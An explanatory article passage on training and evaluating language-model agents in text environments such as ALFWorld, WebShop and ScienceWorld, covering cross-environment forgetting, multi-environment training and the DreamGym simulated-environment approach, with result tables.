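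WebShop appears to have more room for improvement, though the highest achievable score is unknown. The best agents now score more than 20 points higher than the human experts did in 2022, but this doesn't mean they shop better. The experts searched the full catalogue, where their queries often returned no product that could earn full reward. The agents search only 1,000 products, so a search that returns 50 results covers a twentieth of the catalogue. Strict labels also lower scores. A perfect shopper's score on the small catalogue would show how much of the gap to full reward is due to the agents.

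### Training on one environment and testing on another

The strongest ALFWorld agents were trained on thousands of ALFWorld games, so their scores don't show whether they became better agents in general. In *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (January 2026), Liu, Guan and colleagues tested this by training Llama-3.1-8B with GRPO on one environment at a time and measuring its success on the others. The four environments were ALFWorld, WebShop, ScienceWorld and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes a box to a target without getting it stuck.

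The base model almost never succeeded on WebShop or ScienceWorld, so a drop in its scores there would have been hard to detect. The researchers therefore first fine-tuned it on expert play from ScienceWorld and its own attempts at ALFWorld and WebShop. Each training run then lasted 150 steps. The scores below are averages over the last four saved versions from each of three runs.

| Success rate after training on | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban | ScienceWorld |
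|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of them (starting model) | 21.9% | 38.3% | 14.1% | 18.0% |
| ALFWorld | 82.5% | 30.5% | 9.8% | 10.0% |
| WebShop | 17.0% | 67.0% | 9.0% | 13.8% |
| Sokoban | 20.0% | 34.0% | 49.8% | 13.0% |
| ScienceWorld | 19.8% | 35.8% | 12.0% | 38.2% |

Every model improved by at least 20 points on the environment it was trained on and got worse on the other three, though some of the twelve drops are only about two points. Training on ALFWorld nearly halved the success rate on ScienceWorld, although both consist of finding and handling objects through text commands.

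A second set of runs started from a model whose only preparation was 20 steps of reinforcement learning on WebShop. ALFWorld training cut its WebShop success from 34.4% to 15.2%, and WebShop training cut its ALFWorld success from 25.8% to 10.8%. Its Sokoban scores rose slightly. Both starting models could already solve some tasks in the environments where scores later fell, so the drops are evidence of forgetting and don't show that reinforcement learning teaches nothing general.

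Written reasoning preserved the model's other skills. When the researchers removed it in the second set of runs, ALFWorld success rose from 73.0% to 77.0%, but the same model's WebShop success fell from 15.2% to 0.8%. Someone who looked only at ALFWorld would have chosen the version without reasoning.

Liu and colleagues also tried adding irrelevant text to half the training attempts, such as a line about a monitor showing a shopping page. For the fine-tuned model trained on WebShop, ALFWorld success rose from 17.0% to 25.8%, above its starting level. For the one trained on ALFWorld, WebShop success barely changed. They argue that environments with longer observations and longer tasks preserve other skills better, but with only four environments, this is still a hypothesis.

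Training on many environments at once may avoid much of the forgetting. Xi and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on examples from eleven environments and then let it learn from its own successful attempts across them. ALFWorld success rose from 77.5% to 88.0%, WebShop success from 66.5% to 76.5%, and none of the eleven scores fell. That test covered only environments in the training mix. *CAST* (2026) uses a stricter design, in which agents train on three games and then play ALFWorld and WebShop with no further training, so they can't score well by learning details of ALFWorld during training, such as where mugs are usually found.

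### Training where no simulator exists

Most real tasks can't be reset and have no record of the correct outcome. One response is to train a language model to imitate the environment. *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) does this with a system called DreamGym. Its model reads the task, the history, the agent's latest action and some similar recorded experiences. It reasons about what would happen, then writes the next observation and the reward. It also makes new variants of tasks that the agent solves only some of the time.

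DreamGym was tested on WebShop, ALFWorld and WebArena-Lite, a set of tasks on realistic websites that are slow to run and hard to reset. Every agent in this table is the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, trained with GRPO. A step is one action and its result.

| Training | WebShop | ALFWorld | WebArena-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80,000 steps in the real environment | 66.1% | 79.8% | 6.1% |
| DreamGym only | 68.3% | 71.0% | 12.7% |
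| DreamGym, then 5,000 real steps | 72.1% | 82.4% | 11.2% |

On WebShop, training in the imitation environment worked about as well as training in the real one. On ALFWorld, it was 8.8 points worse for this model and 3 to 5 points worse for two Llama models, perhaps because the imitating model has to remember where it put everything. A short period of training in the real environment closed the gap. The researchers write that agents trained in DreamGym exceed 30% on the website tasks, but the highest rate in their results is 14.5%. Training in DreamGym doubled the success rate on those tasks, which was very low to begin with.

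DreamGym's agents took no real steps in the second row, but the imitating model had already learned from recorded behaviour in each environment. Chen and colleagues found that 2,000 to 10,000 recorded steps were enough for competitive results. Someone still has to collect those steps and decide which of them ended in success, so DreamGym reduces the need for a simulator without removing it.

*Masked Diffusion Language Models are Strong and Steerable Text-Based World Models* (2026) shows the same dependence in ALFWorld. Its roughly 1,000 demonstrations come from the game's built-in expert, which reads the hidden facts. A script computes rewards from the transcript without consulting the game. It gives the full reward for reaching the goal, 0.35 for taking, changing and placing an object, and 0.03 for only picking something up. The researchers added the partial credit because small models otherwise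 kept exploring. An equivalent script would be much harder to write for a task nobody had already formalised.

Some training methods have been tested outside simulators. WebShop agents kept most of their task score on the real Amazon and eBay sites, and the walking robot that learned from a privileged teacher crossed real mud and snow. LEAP's published results are all from ALFWorld, WebShop and InterCode, so they don't show whether corrections from an informed language model would help an agent in a real home or shop.

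Environments that need little compute nevertheless allow experiments that would be impractical elsewhere. A full *BLPO* training run on ALFWorld took 15.5 hours on four graphics processors, so the researchers could remove one component at a time and train again. Liu and colleagues needed at least 21 training runs to compare their environments. Chen and Chen stored 1,376 game states and edited what the agent read in each, which is possible only if a program can return an agent to exactly the same situation. They could test an agent in 15 to 40 minutes. Xi and colleagues put fourteen environments behind one interface with standard commands to start, act and reset, so a researcher can add a second or third environment to a study with little extra work.

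DreamGym's strongest evidence comes from WebShop and ALFWorld. Chen and colleagues could compare training in an imitated environment with training in the real one there, because running 80,000 real steps is practical on both. On the slower websites, where an imitation would be most useful, the real training used for comparison barely worked.
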